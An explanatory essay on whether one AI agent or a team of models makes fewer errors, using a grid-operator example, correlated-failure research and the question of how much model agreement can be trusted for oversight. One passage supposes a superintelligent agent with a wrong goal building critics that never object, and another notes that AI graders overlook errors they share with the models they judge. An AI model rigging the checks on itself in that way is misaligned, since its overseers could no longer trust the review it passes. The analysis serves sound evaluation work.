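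A superintelligent agent could train separate critics instead of imagining them. It could train them on records it had never used, give them a different architecture, and show them the raw evidence before sharing its own opinion. This is a good answer to the objection about shared gaps, because the agent would only need to know that it probably had gaps, not where they were. But it would still choose the training data, so a mistaken belief about which records are reliable could pass to every critic. An agent with a wrong goal could also build critics that never object.

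Such an arrangement also looks much like a team, and researchers disagree about where a single agent ends and a team begins. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, count a system as a single agent if one model does everything in one sequential loop, even if it reviews its own work. For Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, a system has several agents once one line of reasoning can read another's output, so five identical copies in discussion would count as a team. The operator instead needs to know whether the critic can be right when the agent is wrong, and whether its objection can change what happens. Five copies with the same gaps barely meet the first condition, but a separately trained critic that can halt a request meets both, no matter who built it.

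By that test, a superintelligence that builds different critics and obeys their objections is no longer working alone. The reply shows that one agent might assemble its own team, but it also implies that the protection against error comes from the team. The remaining disagreement is over who chooses the critics and who can overrule them.

### What repeated attempts can remove

Asking one model many times is the cheapest imitation of a team, and it works only against variance. Suppose the line will reach 80°C, but the agent uses an outdated figure for wind cooling, so its estimates average 84°C. Individual estimates also vary around that average with a standard deviation of 6°C. For the average of n attempts,

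expected squared error = bias² + variance/n = 16 + 36/n

The expected squared error is 52 for one attempt, 25 for four, and 20 for nine. More attempts cannot bring it below 16, because every attempt uses the same wind figure.

Now suppose each forecaster on a team is worse than the agent. Each varies by 6°C between attempts and has a fixed bias of typically 6°C, but their biases are independent and equally likely to make a forecast too high or too low. One such forecaster has an expected squared error of 72. Averaging five of them reduces it to 14.4, which is lower than the agent can reach with unlimited attempts, and averaging nine reduces it to 8.

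As in the jury theorem, taking a vote among more answers lowers accuracy when a model is usually wrong. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's task with the four candidates, where the copies were each given part of the evidence, a vote among five answers was right 7.7% of the time and a vote among thirty only 1.0%.

### Repeating the best model or mixing several

Repeating the best model has often beaten mixing it with weaker ones. However, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, found that a mix of open models outscored OpenAI's GPT-4o. Several models answered each question, and then models combined the answers. The system scored 65.1% to GPT-4o's 57.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often a judge prefers a system's answers to reference answers.

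Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether the improvement came from using different models. They took six models that scored between 25.4% and 53.1% alone. With the same model combining the answers in both cases, one answer from each of the six scored 59.1%, while six answers from the best model scored 65.7%. These scores measure preferences rather than errors, but tests with correct answers gave a similar result. Three small models specialised in general knowledge, code and mathematics respectively, and combining repeated answers from the right specialist beat all 13 mixtures in every subject.

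That comparison requires knowing which specialist is right for each question. When questions from all three subjects were mixed together without labels, running the best all-round model repeatedly scored 59.7%, and two of the 13 mixtures did slightly better, at 59.9% and 60.0%. Li and colleagues also found that the members' average accuracy and the variety of their answers both helped, but accuracy mattered more in every subject, and about three times as much in code.

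A second model helped most when it was nearly as accurate as the first. Li and colleagues combined thirty answers from one model on general knowledge questions. Adding answers from an equally accurate model raised accuracy by about two percentage points, while adding answers from a model five points worse lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points. The operator's agent at 95% and systems at 90% are also five points apart, which is a reason to test the mixture before trusting it. However, Li and colleagues used small models from 2024 and had another model combine the answers by rewriting them. A weighted vote could have given the weaker model less influence.

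A related question is whether to train several networks or one larger one. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) examined this for networks that classify images. Researchers had valued groups of networks partly because they performed better on unfamiliar images and gave better estimates of their own uncertainty. The study found that a single larger network could match these benefits, and that performance on unfamiliar images mostly followed from accuracy on familiar ones.

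Groups may do better when training data are scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a fixed 200 million tokens of text, with no limit on computing power. Enlarging a single model improved it only up to a limit, and averaging the predictions of separately trained models reached a better limit. The researchers then trained a single model, an eighth of the group's size, to imitate the group. It kept 83% of the benefit, so one model could do most of this group's work, but the researchers had to train the group first.

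### Comparisons at equal cost

Many studies that report a team beating a single agent let the team call the model many times and the single agent only once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies for this imbalance. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues (2025), a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average. A simple vote among five agents' first answers, taken before any discussion, was right 74.7% of the time, but after discussion the agents were right only 71.5% of the time. The team's gain over a single answer came from the extra attempts, and discussion reduced it.

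Across five of the studies, teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons. In 53 of those, they no longer beat the single model when it could also answer repeatedly. In all comparisons with repeated answers or a matched budget, teams scored an average of 4.2 points lower than the single model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the nine studies deliberately, and six of them set out to question the value of teams, so these figures cannot show how often teams help in general.

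Tran and Kiela gave both sides the same limit on reasoning tokens. They tested four models on two sets of questions that require linking several facts:

| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single agent | Best kind of team on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

At 100 tokens, neither the single agent nor the team could reason much. With larger token budgets, the single agent did as well or better on average, but there were exceptions. For example, on the harder questions with 5,000 tokens, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% as a debating team and 41.9% as a single agent. Asking the single agent to analyse the question before answering raised its score to 45.5%.

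A team that makes more errors than a single agent can still be right on some questions the agent gets wrong. In one comparison on 1,175 questions, Tran and Kiela's step-by-step team correctly answered 72 that the single agent missed, and the agent correctly answered 124 that the team missed. Replacing the agent with the team would therefore lose 52 correct answers, but someone who could tell which of the two was right would get 72 more than the agent alone.

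Whether a team outperforms a single agent depends heavily on the task. Kim and colleagues compared single agents and teams in 260 configurations with matched computing budgets. The largest gain from using a team was 81%, on financial analysis that agents could divide into parts. The largest loss was 70%, on planning in which each step depended on the one before. Teams tended to do worse than the single agent when the single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) offers an explanation. Its theory predicts that adding members to a system near its limit achieves little, while less correlated errors or better communication can still help.

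The 45% threshold is only a rough guide. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested customer-service agents that follow a written policy, and the single agent was the better choice at every level of capability, at a fraction of the cost. When the researchers replaced the model that played the customer, one tie became a ten-point gain for the team. An operator whose agent is right 95% of the time would probably gain little from adding copies of similar models, but these experiments did not test the effect of adding an engineer who has inspected the line.

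### Running an equal-budget test

The second attempt at the switching plans matched the team's computing time. For a fair comparison of verdicts, the agent also needs the same information and the same number of attempts as the team. Discussion makes the team's cost easy to underestimate. If K members answer in T rounds, and from the second round on each reads the others' previous answers, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the discussion uses as many tokens as

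KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

separate answers, where r is the fraction of a call's tokens that belong to the answer. With three members, two rounds and r = 0.5, this comes to 6 + 3 = 9 answers. If the stronger agent costs three times as much per token, the same money buys three attempts by the agent.

The operator cannot give the agent and the team equal money, tokens and time all at once, so should decide which matters most before seeing any results. The operator can conclude that the team is better only if the agent had at least as much of that resource. The operator can conclude that the team is unnecessary only if the agent does at least as well without using more. The agent must also have access to any tool the team can use, such as a network simulation.

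Suppose the operator runs four arrangements on 1,000 past requests and gets these results:

| Arrangement | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| Agent, one attempt | 50 |
| Agent, the team's budget | 45 |
| Agent, the team's budget and the members' evidence | 35 |
| Team | 28 |

Extra attempts removed five errors, and the members' evidence removed ten more. Only the last seven errors removed could be due to having a team, and those might be luck. If the team was right on 17 requests that the agent got wrong, and wrong on 10 that the agent got right, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in four. The operator should run more cases before paying for a team, and should count false approvals separately, since a few burnt-out lines could outweigh all the other errors.

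If the team outperforms the single agent, the operator can test whether discussion helped by replacing the members' messages with messages about other requests. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did this on the four-candidate task, accuracy rose from 18.2% to 24.8%, although the runs with irrelevant messages also used more tokens. The real messages probably drew members towards the wrong candidate.

A test on past requests will underrate a team whose members can inspect things in person, because old files contain only what somebody wrote down. For one winter, the operator could also send live requests to both the agent and the team, and let the engineer visit the line before voting. The agent should receive the engineer's notes and photographs but not the verdict. If the agent then does as well as the team, the operator can do without the engineer's vote but still needs the observations.

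## Measuring how often every reasoner fails on the same case

A majority vote of the operator's three systems is right 97.2% of the time only if their errors are independent. Every group size calculated from Condorcet's theorem depends on the same assumption. Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when they began to rely on several programs, written by separate teams for the same job, to control aircraft and railways.

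### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *N-version programming*, separate teams write N programs from one specification. The programs run on the same inputs, and the system adopts the majority's output, in the hope that different teams make different mistakes. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Swedish State Railways did the same for signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the two programs disagreed. The cost of writing everything several times kept the method mostly within safety-critical systems. But according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap that people are experimenting with it again.

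Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million further tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program, an earlier version of which had already been run on several million tests.

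Six of the programs never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If programs with these failure rates failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 126 of the million tests, but they did so on 1,255. Three or more would be expected to fail together about once in two million tests, but they did so 704 times in one million. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. Knight and Leveson therefore rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

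Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson found no flaw in the specification that would explain these errors. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the shared ones they had examined occurred at both universities. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

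Voting would still have helped. The published counts imply that a randomly chosen program fails on about 702 tests per million, while at least two of three randomly chosen programs fail on about 37. A vote among three therefore cuts failures by a factor of about 19, though the factor would be more than 600 if the programs failed independently. Using one of the six programs that never failed would have been better than voting, but nobody could have picked them out using the 200 acceptance tests, because all 27 programs had passed those.

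Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other applications. The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused some of these critics of inaccuracies. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) reports that experiments by other researchers confirmed Knight and Leveson's conclusion.

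### Why separate work still produces shared failures

The students worked separately, so something other than copying must have linked their failures. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) offers the explanation that some cases are hard for everyone.

Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on case x. If two teams work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on that case is θ(x) × θ(x). To get the overall chance of a joint failure, we average this square over all the cases that may come up. The average of a square is always the square of the average plus the variance, so

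chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the whole answer if failures are independent. The second is zero only if every case is equally hard.

Suppose 90% of the grid operator's requests are easy, and each system has a 1% chance of misjudging each one. The other 10% are hard, perhaps because the line crosses terrain that no weather station covers, and each system has a 50% chance of misjudging each of those. The average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9%. If failures were independent, two systems would both fail on 0.059² = 0.35% of requests. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5%, about seven times as high. Once one system has failed, the chance that the second also fails rises from 5.9% to 42.5%, because the first failure makes it likely that the request is hard.

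A majority vote reduces errors only slightly in this example. Each system is wrong on half the hard requests, so a majority is also wrong on half of them, no matter how many systems vote. The overall error rate falls from 5.9% for one system to 5.03% for three, but never goes below 5%, so the operator's single agent, which is right 95% of the time, does as well as an unlimited number of these systems. The chance that *every* system fails falls much faster, to 1.25% for three systems, 0.31% for five and 0.02% for nine. A large team will almost always include a system that is right about a hard request, but a vote cannot identify which one.

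Knight and Leveson's counts fit this explanation. A random pair of their programs failed together on about 13 tests per million, while the squared average failure rate is about 0.5 per million. If Eckhardt and Lee are right, differences in difficulty account for about 96% of the joint failures. In questionnaires, the students also gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest, which supports this explanation.

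### Methods that find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from the same pool of possible programs, so a case that is hard for one team is equally hard for the next. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, dropped this assumption. If one program comes from method A and the other from method B, each method has its own difficulty for each case, and

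chance that both fail = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance measures whether the same cases are hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the grid example, suppose method A calculates the line's temperature from the weather, while method B compares the request with similar evenings in the past. Each still has a 50% chance of failure on 10% of requests and a 1% chance on the rest, but A's difficult requests are those with missing weather data, and B's are those with no similar past evening. If these two groups never overlap, both methods fail together on 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.11% of requests. This is less than a third of the 0.35% expected if their failures were independent, and far below the 2.5%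 for two systems with the same method.

A mixed pair is also never more likely to fail together than the two unmixed pairs are on average, because (θ for A − θ for B)² cannot be negative. Mixing methods can still be a mistake if one method is much worse, since two programs of the better method may then fail together less often than the mixed pair.

Littlewood and Miller's result describes what different methods can achieve, but it does not identify which methods fail on different cases. Knight and Leveson's programmers trained at different universities and chose their own algorithms, yet they still made the same mistakes.

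### The limit on averaged estimates

For numerical estimates, shared errors put a floor under the error of the average. Suppose n forecasters predict the line's temperature. Their errors average zero over many evenings, each has an expected squared error of σ², and the errors of any two correlate at ρ. When we square the sum of their errors, we get n squares, each with an expected value of σ², and n(n − 1) products of two different errors, each with an expected value of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives

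expected squared error of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Only the second term shrinks as forecasters join. At ρ = 0.5, two forecasters have 75% of the squared error of one, five have 60% and ten have 55%, and no team can get below 50%.

In the earlier example, nine independent forecasters with a typical error of 6°C matched an agent with a typical error of 2°C. If the forecasters' errors have a correlation of just 0.05, matching the agent takes 16 forecasters. If the correlation is one ninth or more, no number of forecasters can match it, because σ²ρ alone is then at least 36/9 = 4, the agent's squared error.

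The three models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* had errors that correlated at 0.77. By this formula, averaging any number of models with that correlation would remove at most about 23% of the squared error. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, so averaging could remove 70 to 90%. These figures are rough because real forecasters differ in accuracy and their errors do not always average zero.

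### The limit on chosen answers

The accuracy of verdicts has a different limit, 1 − β, where β is the share of cases on which every member is wrong. Any rule that picks one member's answer fails on those cases. If the best member is wrong on 10% of cases and every member is wrong on 4%, even a perfect rule for choosing whom to believe can correct the best member's errors on only the other 6%.

The limit does not apply to a rule that can produce an answer none of the reasoners gave. If three switches control a lamp and three engineers each know the position of a different switch, all three may guess wrongly whether the lamp is on, but someone who hears all three positions can work it out. Three wrong temperature forecasts can also average to the right temperature.

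Pairwise correlations do not determine β, even when they are all zero. In an example by Chen, three systems are each wrong on 50% of cases, and each pair is wrong together on 25%, as independence predicts. Yet all three may be wrong on 25% of cases or on none, compared with 12.5% for three fully independent systems. The operator therefore has to count the cases on which every reasoner fails.

### How alike language models err

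Language models often choose the same wrong answer, even though rival companies build them in different ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 349 models on one public set of multiple-choice questions, most of which had ten options, and 71 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 13% and 33%.

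Two models from the same company agreed on more wrong answers. On the first set, a shared company, a shared architecture and higher accuracy each added between 5 and 8 percentage points to this agreement. On the second set, a shared company added only about 2 points, while raising the accuracy of both models by one standard deviation added about 13. Using models from different companies is therefore, by itself, weak protection against shared errors. One pair of models from Google and Writer, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

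This measure matters for a vote among several options, because a minority of right answers can win if the wrong answers are scattered but loses if they are identical. It is useless for an approve-or-reject decision, because each request has only one wrong answer and two systems that are both wrong always agree.

A measure that also works for two options compares how often reasoners agree with how often they would agree by chance. Two independent systems that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of requests and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 90%, they have closed (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 44% of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended this measure to questions with more options:

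similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

To calculate observed agreement, Goel and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, add up the products and average the sums over all questions. Two models that are always wrong in different ways therefore no longer count as similar. To calculate chance agreement, they assume that each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. A score of zero means the models are as similar as independent models of the same accuracy, and a negative score means they are less similar than that. Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of popular frontier models became more similar as the models became more capable.

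Two studies using different measures thus found that more capable models make more similar errors. More capable models can still fail together less often, because they make fewer errors overall. If two models each miss 30% of questions and share half of those errors, they both fail on 15%. If two better models each miss 5% and share four fifths of those errors, they both fail on only 4%. The better pair is safer, although adding the second model removes a smaller fraction of the first one's errors.

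Some of the increase may also come from the tests. As models stop missing easy questions, a larger share of their remaining "errors" will be on questions that are ambiguous or have a wrong official answer, where good models tend to agree on an answer that differs from the official one. Neither possibility fully explains the pattern, but both are reasons to inspect shared errors before attributing them to the models.

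### When 67 models all fail

Most of this evidence concerns pairs, but Chen measured how often every model in a large group fails on the same question. The group had 67 models from 21 companies and families. On 330 questions from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on 17 questions, or 5.2%. The best model answered 83.6% correctly. Choosing a correct answer whenever at least one model gave one would have scored 94.8%.

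Chen then used the pairwise correlations to predict how often all 67 language models would fail on the same question. He used a standard statistical model in which one shared factor, such as the question's difficulty, makes every language model more or less likely to err. Fitted to the measured correlations, it predicted that this would happen on 2.1% of questions, and the real rate was about 2.5 times as high. Giving each pair its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The discrepancy was absent for two language models and grew steadily with the size of the group. We would expect this if every language model fails a few questions for a common reason, because such questions account for few of the failures shared by any one pair but most of those shared by a large group.

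The question format greatly affected how often every model failed. On 130 difficult multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the options and asked 18 models to write their own answers, all 18 failed on the same 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7%. Lucky guesses explain part of this difference, since if 18 models guessed blindly among four options, at least one would be right 99.4% of the time. An approve-or-reject verdict is even easier to guess, so a low β may hide shared ignorance. The operator could guard against this by also asking each system which component would fail first and grading that answer.

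Seventeen shared failures are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the shared-failure rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, and the 90% interval for the factor of 2.5 runs from 1.7 to 3.4. On programming problems, Chen's estimate rests on only five shared failures in 63. Some of the 17 mathematics questions may have wrong answer keys, which would make correct models appear to fail together. Chen also left out models that reason at length before answering, so the strongest systems of 2026 may well fail together less often on these questions. The study is a preprint, and other researchers have yet to confirm its figures. Even so, any smaller team drawn from the same 67 models would have failed completely on at least those 17 questions, because adding a member can never raise β.

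*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* shows the opposite problem. The limit was high, at 98.4%, but the majority vote reached only 84.3%, below even the best model. Only five of the 305 questions were missed by all fifteen models, which gives a 95% interval for β of roughly 0.5% to 3.8%. Even this low β is weak evidence against the models, because several of the five questions were poor tests of legal knowledge: one depended on a document the models never saw, one was ambiguous and one concerned a disputed doctrine.

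### Measuring shared failures among the operator's systems

The operator can make the same measurements on past requests:

1. Collect requests whose correct answers are now known, in the same proportions as the requests expected in future.
2. Have the agent and every team member judge each request alone.
3. Calculate each one's accuracy and the error correlation of each pair.
4. Count the requests on which every member was wrong, and calculate an interval for β.
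5. Compare 1 − β with the agent's accuracy.

Suppose the operator tests the agent and the three weaker systems on 400 requests and gets these results:

| Who was wrong | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Each weaker system | 40 | 10% |
| Each pair of weaker systems | 20 | 5% |
| All three weaker systems | 14 | 3.5% |
| Majority of the three | 32 | 8% |
| Agent | 20 | 5% |
| Agent and all three | 9 | 2.25% |

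For two systems that are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and wrong together with probability p₁₂, the error correlation is

ρ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂)/√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation between failures is (0.05 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.44 for each pair of reasoners. If the three failed independently, they would all fail on 0.1% of requests, but the measured rate is 3.5%, which is 35 times as high.

Chen calculates the interval with the Clopper–Pearson method, which keeps every value of β that would not make the observed count very unlikely. With 14 shared failures in 400 requests, the 95% interval runs from about 1.9% to 5.8%. The highest accuracy any vote among the three systems could reach is therefore between 94.2% and 98.1%, with a best estimate of 96.5%. The agent scored 95%, so even a perfect way of choosing among the three might not beat it. Their actual majority vote scored 92%.

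The operator should also count the failures that the agent shares with the whole team. The agent was wrong on 20 requests, and on nine of these no one on the team was right. The team could therefore correct at most eleven of the agent's errors, or 2.75% of all requests. If those eleven would have caused little damage, the operator can use the agent alone. If several would have burnt out a line, the operator should look for a way to recognise them.

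A large gap between 1 − β and the agent's accuracy shows only that there is room for improvement. On one mix of tests, Chen found that the best of fifteen models scored 92.3% and a perfect selector would have scored 96.7%. A program trained to pick the right model for each question gained about 9% of that difference, which could easily have been luck. Three stronger selectors did no better than the best model or did worse.

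### How many cases a rare failure requires

As with the agent's own accuracy, if n graded requests include no shared failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that β is below about 3/n. Showing that β is below 1% therefore takes about 300 requests without a shared failure, or a month at ten requests a day. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000, or ten months. At the same rate, showing that the systems fail together less than once in a million requests would take more than 800 years.

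Estimating a rare rate takes even more graded requests than putting a limit on it. The relative uncertainty depends on the number of shared failures rather than the number of requests, and it takes about 100 failures to estimate the rate to within 20%. If β is 0.1%, observing that many failures takes about 100,000 graded requests.

Butler and Finelli used this arithmetic to argue that nobody can establish by testing that life-critical programs are reliable enough. Suppose each program fails about once in 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, two programs fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, that is a thousand times more often than assumed, but a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal it. Feasible experiments can refute independence, as Knight and Leveson's did, but they cannot establish it for systems this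 reliable, so engineers who multiply small failure rates to get a very small one are relying on an assumption they cannot confirm.

An operator who can tolerate one shared failure in a thousand needs less testing. Testing can also go faster if the operator knows when shared failures tend to occur. If a tenth of requests arrive during storms and almost all shared failures occur then, 300 storm requests without a shared failure would suggest an overall rate below about 0.1%. This shortcut fails if the reasoners also share a blind spot in good weather that nobody thought to look for.

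### When nobody can grade the answer

All these measurements require knowing the correct answers. Even without them, when two systems disagree about approving a request, we know one must be wrong, so if they disagree on 10% of requests, their error rates add up to at least 10%. Agreement reveals much less, because three systems agree whether they are all wrong or all right. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that a shared failure can be mistaken for successful corroboration.

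Gradient Institute suggests treating unanimous agreement on new or ambiguous cases as a possible warning sign. In the operator's test, the three systems were unanimous on 340 of the 400 requests and wrong on 14 of those, or 4.1%. When they split, the majority was wrong 30% of the time. Unanimous verdicts were therefore much more reliable than split ones, but if the systems had erred independently, the expected error rate for unanimous verdicts would have been only 0.14%. Checking a random sample of unanimous verdicts would make more sense than distrusting them all.

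An AI grader can miss the errors it shares with the systems it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers without access to the correct ones, and all nine gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a smaller Qwen model above a Llama model that was ten percentage points more accurate. If the grid operator used the single agent to grade the three systems, the agent would miss nine of their fourteen shared failures because it made the same mistakes.

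A burnt-out line reveals a false approval, but if every system wrongly rejects a request, the operator never learns that approving it would have been safe. To measure those errors, someone has to inspect a random sample of the lines named in rejected requests. The operator can also insert test requests about lines whose condition an engineer has already established, but these reveal only the kinds of failure the engineer knows how to recognise.

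β remains unknown for questions that no human can check, even after the event. A team of AI systems may fail together on 1% of the problems that people can grade and on far more of the harder ones, and we can't reliably estimate the difference from the measured 1%.

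## Choosing the team and combining its answers

In the operator's test, a vote among the three weaker systems was right on 92% of requests, while the agent was right on 95%. The three systems failed on the same requests too often for voting to correct their errors. A better team needs members that fail on different requests and a rule for identifying which one to follow.

Team members can differ by chance or in their instructions, design or knowledge, and some can be people. Each kind of difference keeps members from sharing some errors but not others, so the operator should know which errors a new member could catch before adding it.

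### Repeated samples and assigned roles

Singer and Garzino Demo name three ways to vary AI agents: stochasticity, perspective and constitution. *Stochasticity* is the easiest to add. A language model chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it chooses unlikely words. A copy running at a high temperature might avoid a misconception that a more predictable copy would repeat. Like any repeated sampling, though, this mainly makes the copies' random errors differ.

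Asking a model the same question several times and taking a vote can help. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested whether deliberately varying the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, makes the vote more accurate. It used 23 small open models and tasks in arithmetic, school mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. Votes among answers at a range of temperatures were 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points less accurate than votes among answers at one temperature, a difference that chance could easily explain.

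*Perspective* means telling copies of one model to reason in different ways. One copy could look for overdue repairs while another studies the weather forecast. This can keep the copies from all overlooking the same thing, because a copy told to check the repair dates is less likely to skip them.

Ferreira and colleagues found that playing roles made small models less accurate. They wrote 50 unconventional characters, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and gave each model the three that were furthest apart in its own internal representations. Teams playing these characters averaged 81.9% after a debate, compared with 84.4% for teams without them. Three nearly identical characters lowered scores even more, by 4.2 to 7.3 points on three of the tasks, so variety did not cause the drop. Playing any character seems to have distracted the models from the question.

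The damage was smaller in more capable models, and on two tasks the largest model did better with characters than with a vote among plain copies. The characters were also unrelated to the tasks. An instruction to check the repair dates might work better than one to speak in riddles, but Ferreira and colleagues did not test roles suited to the task.

### Different models

*Constitution* means using agents with different training data or architectures. An agent trained mainly on legal texts will connect ideas differently from one trained on biology. Language models sometimes invent facts that sound plausible, which a program that follows explicit logical rules is unlikely to do. These differences can keep the agents from sharing the same systematic blind spots.

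Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, asked which models to combine when limited to five forecasts per question. They used 113 yes-or-no questions about events in mid-2025, such as whether Discord would announce plans to sell shares to the public. The candidates were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b with extra training on forecasting questions. They scored the forecasts on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 points and perfect forecasting earns 100.

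The researchers tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one. The best team used the specially trained model twice and Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok once each. They then banned each member in turn and looked for the best team without it:

| Banned model | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 |
| Specially trained model | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | less than 0.1 |
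| Gemini 3 Pro | less than 0.1 |

Grok ranked third in accuracy on its own, but it was the hardest member to replace. GPT-5, Gemini and Kimi made similar predictions, so removing one of them made little difference. Combining GPT-5 with Gemini gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two, whereas adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7.

These gains are probably too high, because Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team using the same 113 questions on which they scored it. They give no confidence intervals and consider the ranking more reliable than the exact figures. All five models scored within a few points of one another, so the team lost little by including the third best. A much weaker system would not necessarily be as valuable just because it gives unusual answers, since a system that guesses at random also disagrees with the others.

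### Different information and human members

Private information, such as what the engineer knows about a corroded joint, can keep team members from making the same errors where changing the model cannot. This information can also come from a different sensor or set of records.

A team may still fail to use information that only one member has. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which four models discussed how to rank four candidates in a student election. The information they shared at the start pointed to the wrong ranking, and each model had decisive facts about a different candidate, which the other models lacked. A ranking's error was the total number of places its candidates were from their correct positions. The teams' error averaged 5.0, compared with 2.6 for one model that had all the facts. It fell to 3.8 when the teams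 knew which member had facts about which candidate. The operator should therefore collect the engineer's observations directly instead of relying on a discussion to bring them out.

People can add different errors as well as different information, and human forecasters' errors are less closely correlated than those of well-known language models. But a person working beside a machine may copy it. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists each made a diagnosis and then reviewed an AI agent's suggestions. When their own diagnosis was wrong, they corrected it in 35.4% to 47.2% of cases, depending on the doctor. They also sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion.

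Whether such advice helps depends on how often people are right without it. Suppose an engineer is right on 90% of requests, and the AI's advice corrects 40% of the engineer's errors. That adds 4 percentage points. But if the engineer also abandons 5% of correct verdicts because of the advice, that removes 4.5 points, so the engineer does slightly worse with the advice than without it. At the same rates, an engineer who is right only 60% of the time would gain 16 points and lose 3.

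Recording the engineer's verdict before revealing the AI's lets the operator measure both effects. It also preserves an independent vote, which the operator can count even if the engineer later changes their mind.

### Selecting members from a pool

The three most accurate candidates may not make the best team if they make the same errors. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (Teng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that rewards difference as well as accuracy. It uses three measurements from past questions: the members' average accuracy, how little their errors overlap, and how differently they spread their confidence over the possible answers.

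To measure how separately two models err, they use a statistic called Yule's Q:

Q = (both right × both wrong − only A right × only B right)/(both right × both wrong + only A right × only B right)

Each phrase stands for a number of questions. Q is 0 if the two models err independently and 1 if one of them never fails without the other. A team's error difference is 1 minus its average Q over all pairs. Teng and colleagues then express each of the three measurements as the number of standard errors above or below the average for the pool, and add them up:

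team score = accuracy + 0.13 × error difference + 0.05 × confidence difference

A computer starts from each candidate in turn, repeatedly adds whichever model raises the score most, and keeps the best team it finds.

They tested this on eleven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, choosing teams of three for seven multiple-choice tests. A program trained to weigh the members' answers combined them. Random teams averaged 71.9%, the three most accurate models 74.7%, and the teams chosen by score 75.5%. Choosing by accuracy alone therefore provided most of the improvement over random choice. Choosing by score produced a different team from choosing by accuracy on only three of the seven tests, where it gained 1.9 points on average. On six other tests, its advantage was only 0.3 points.

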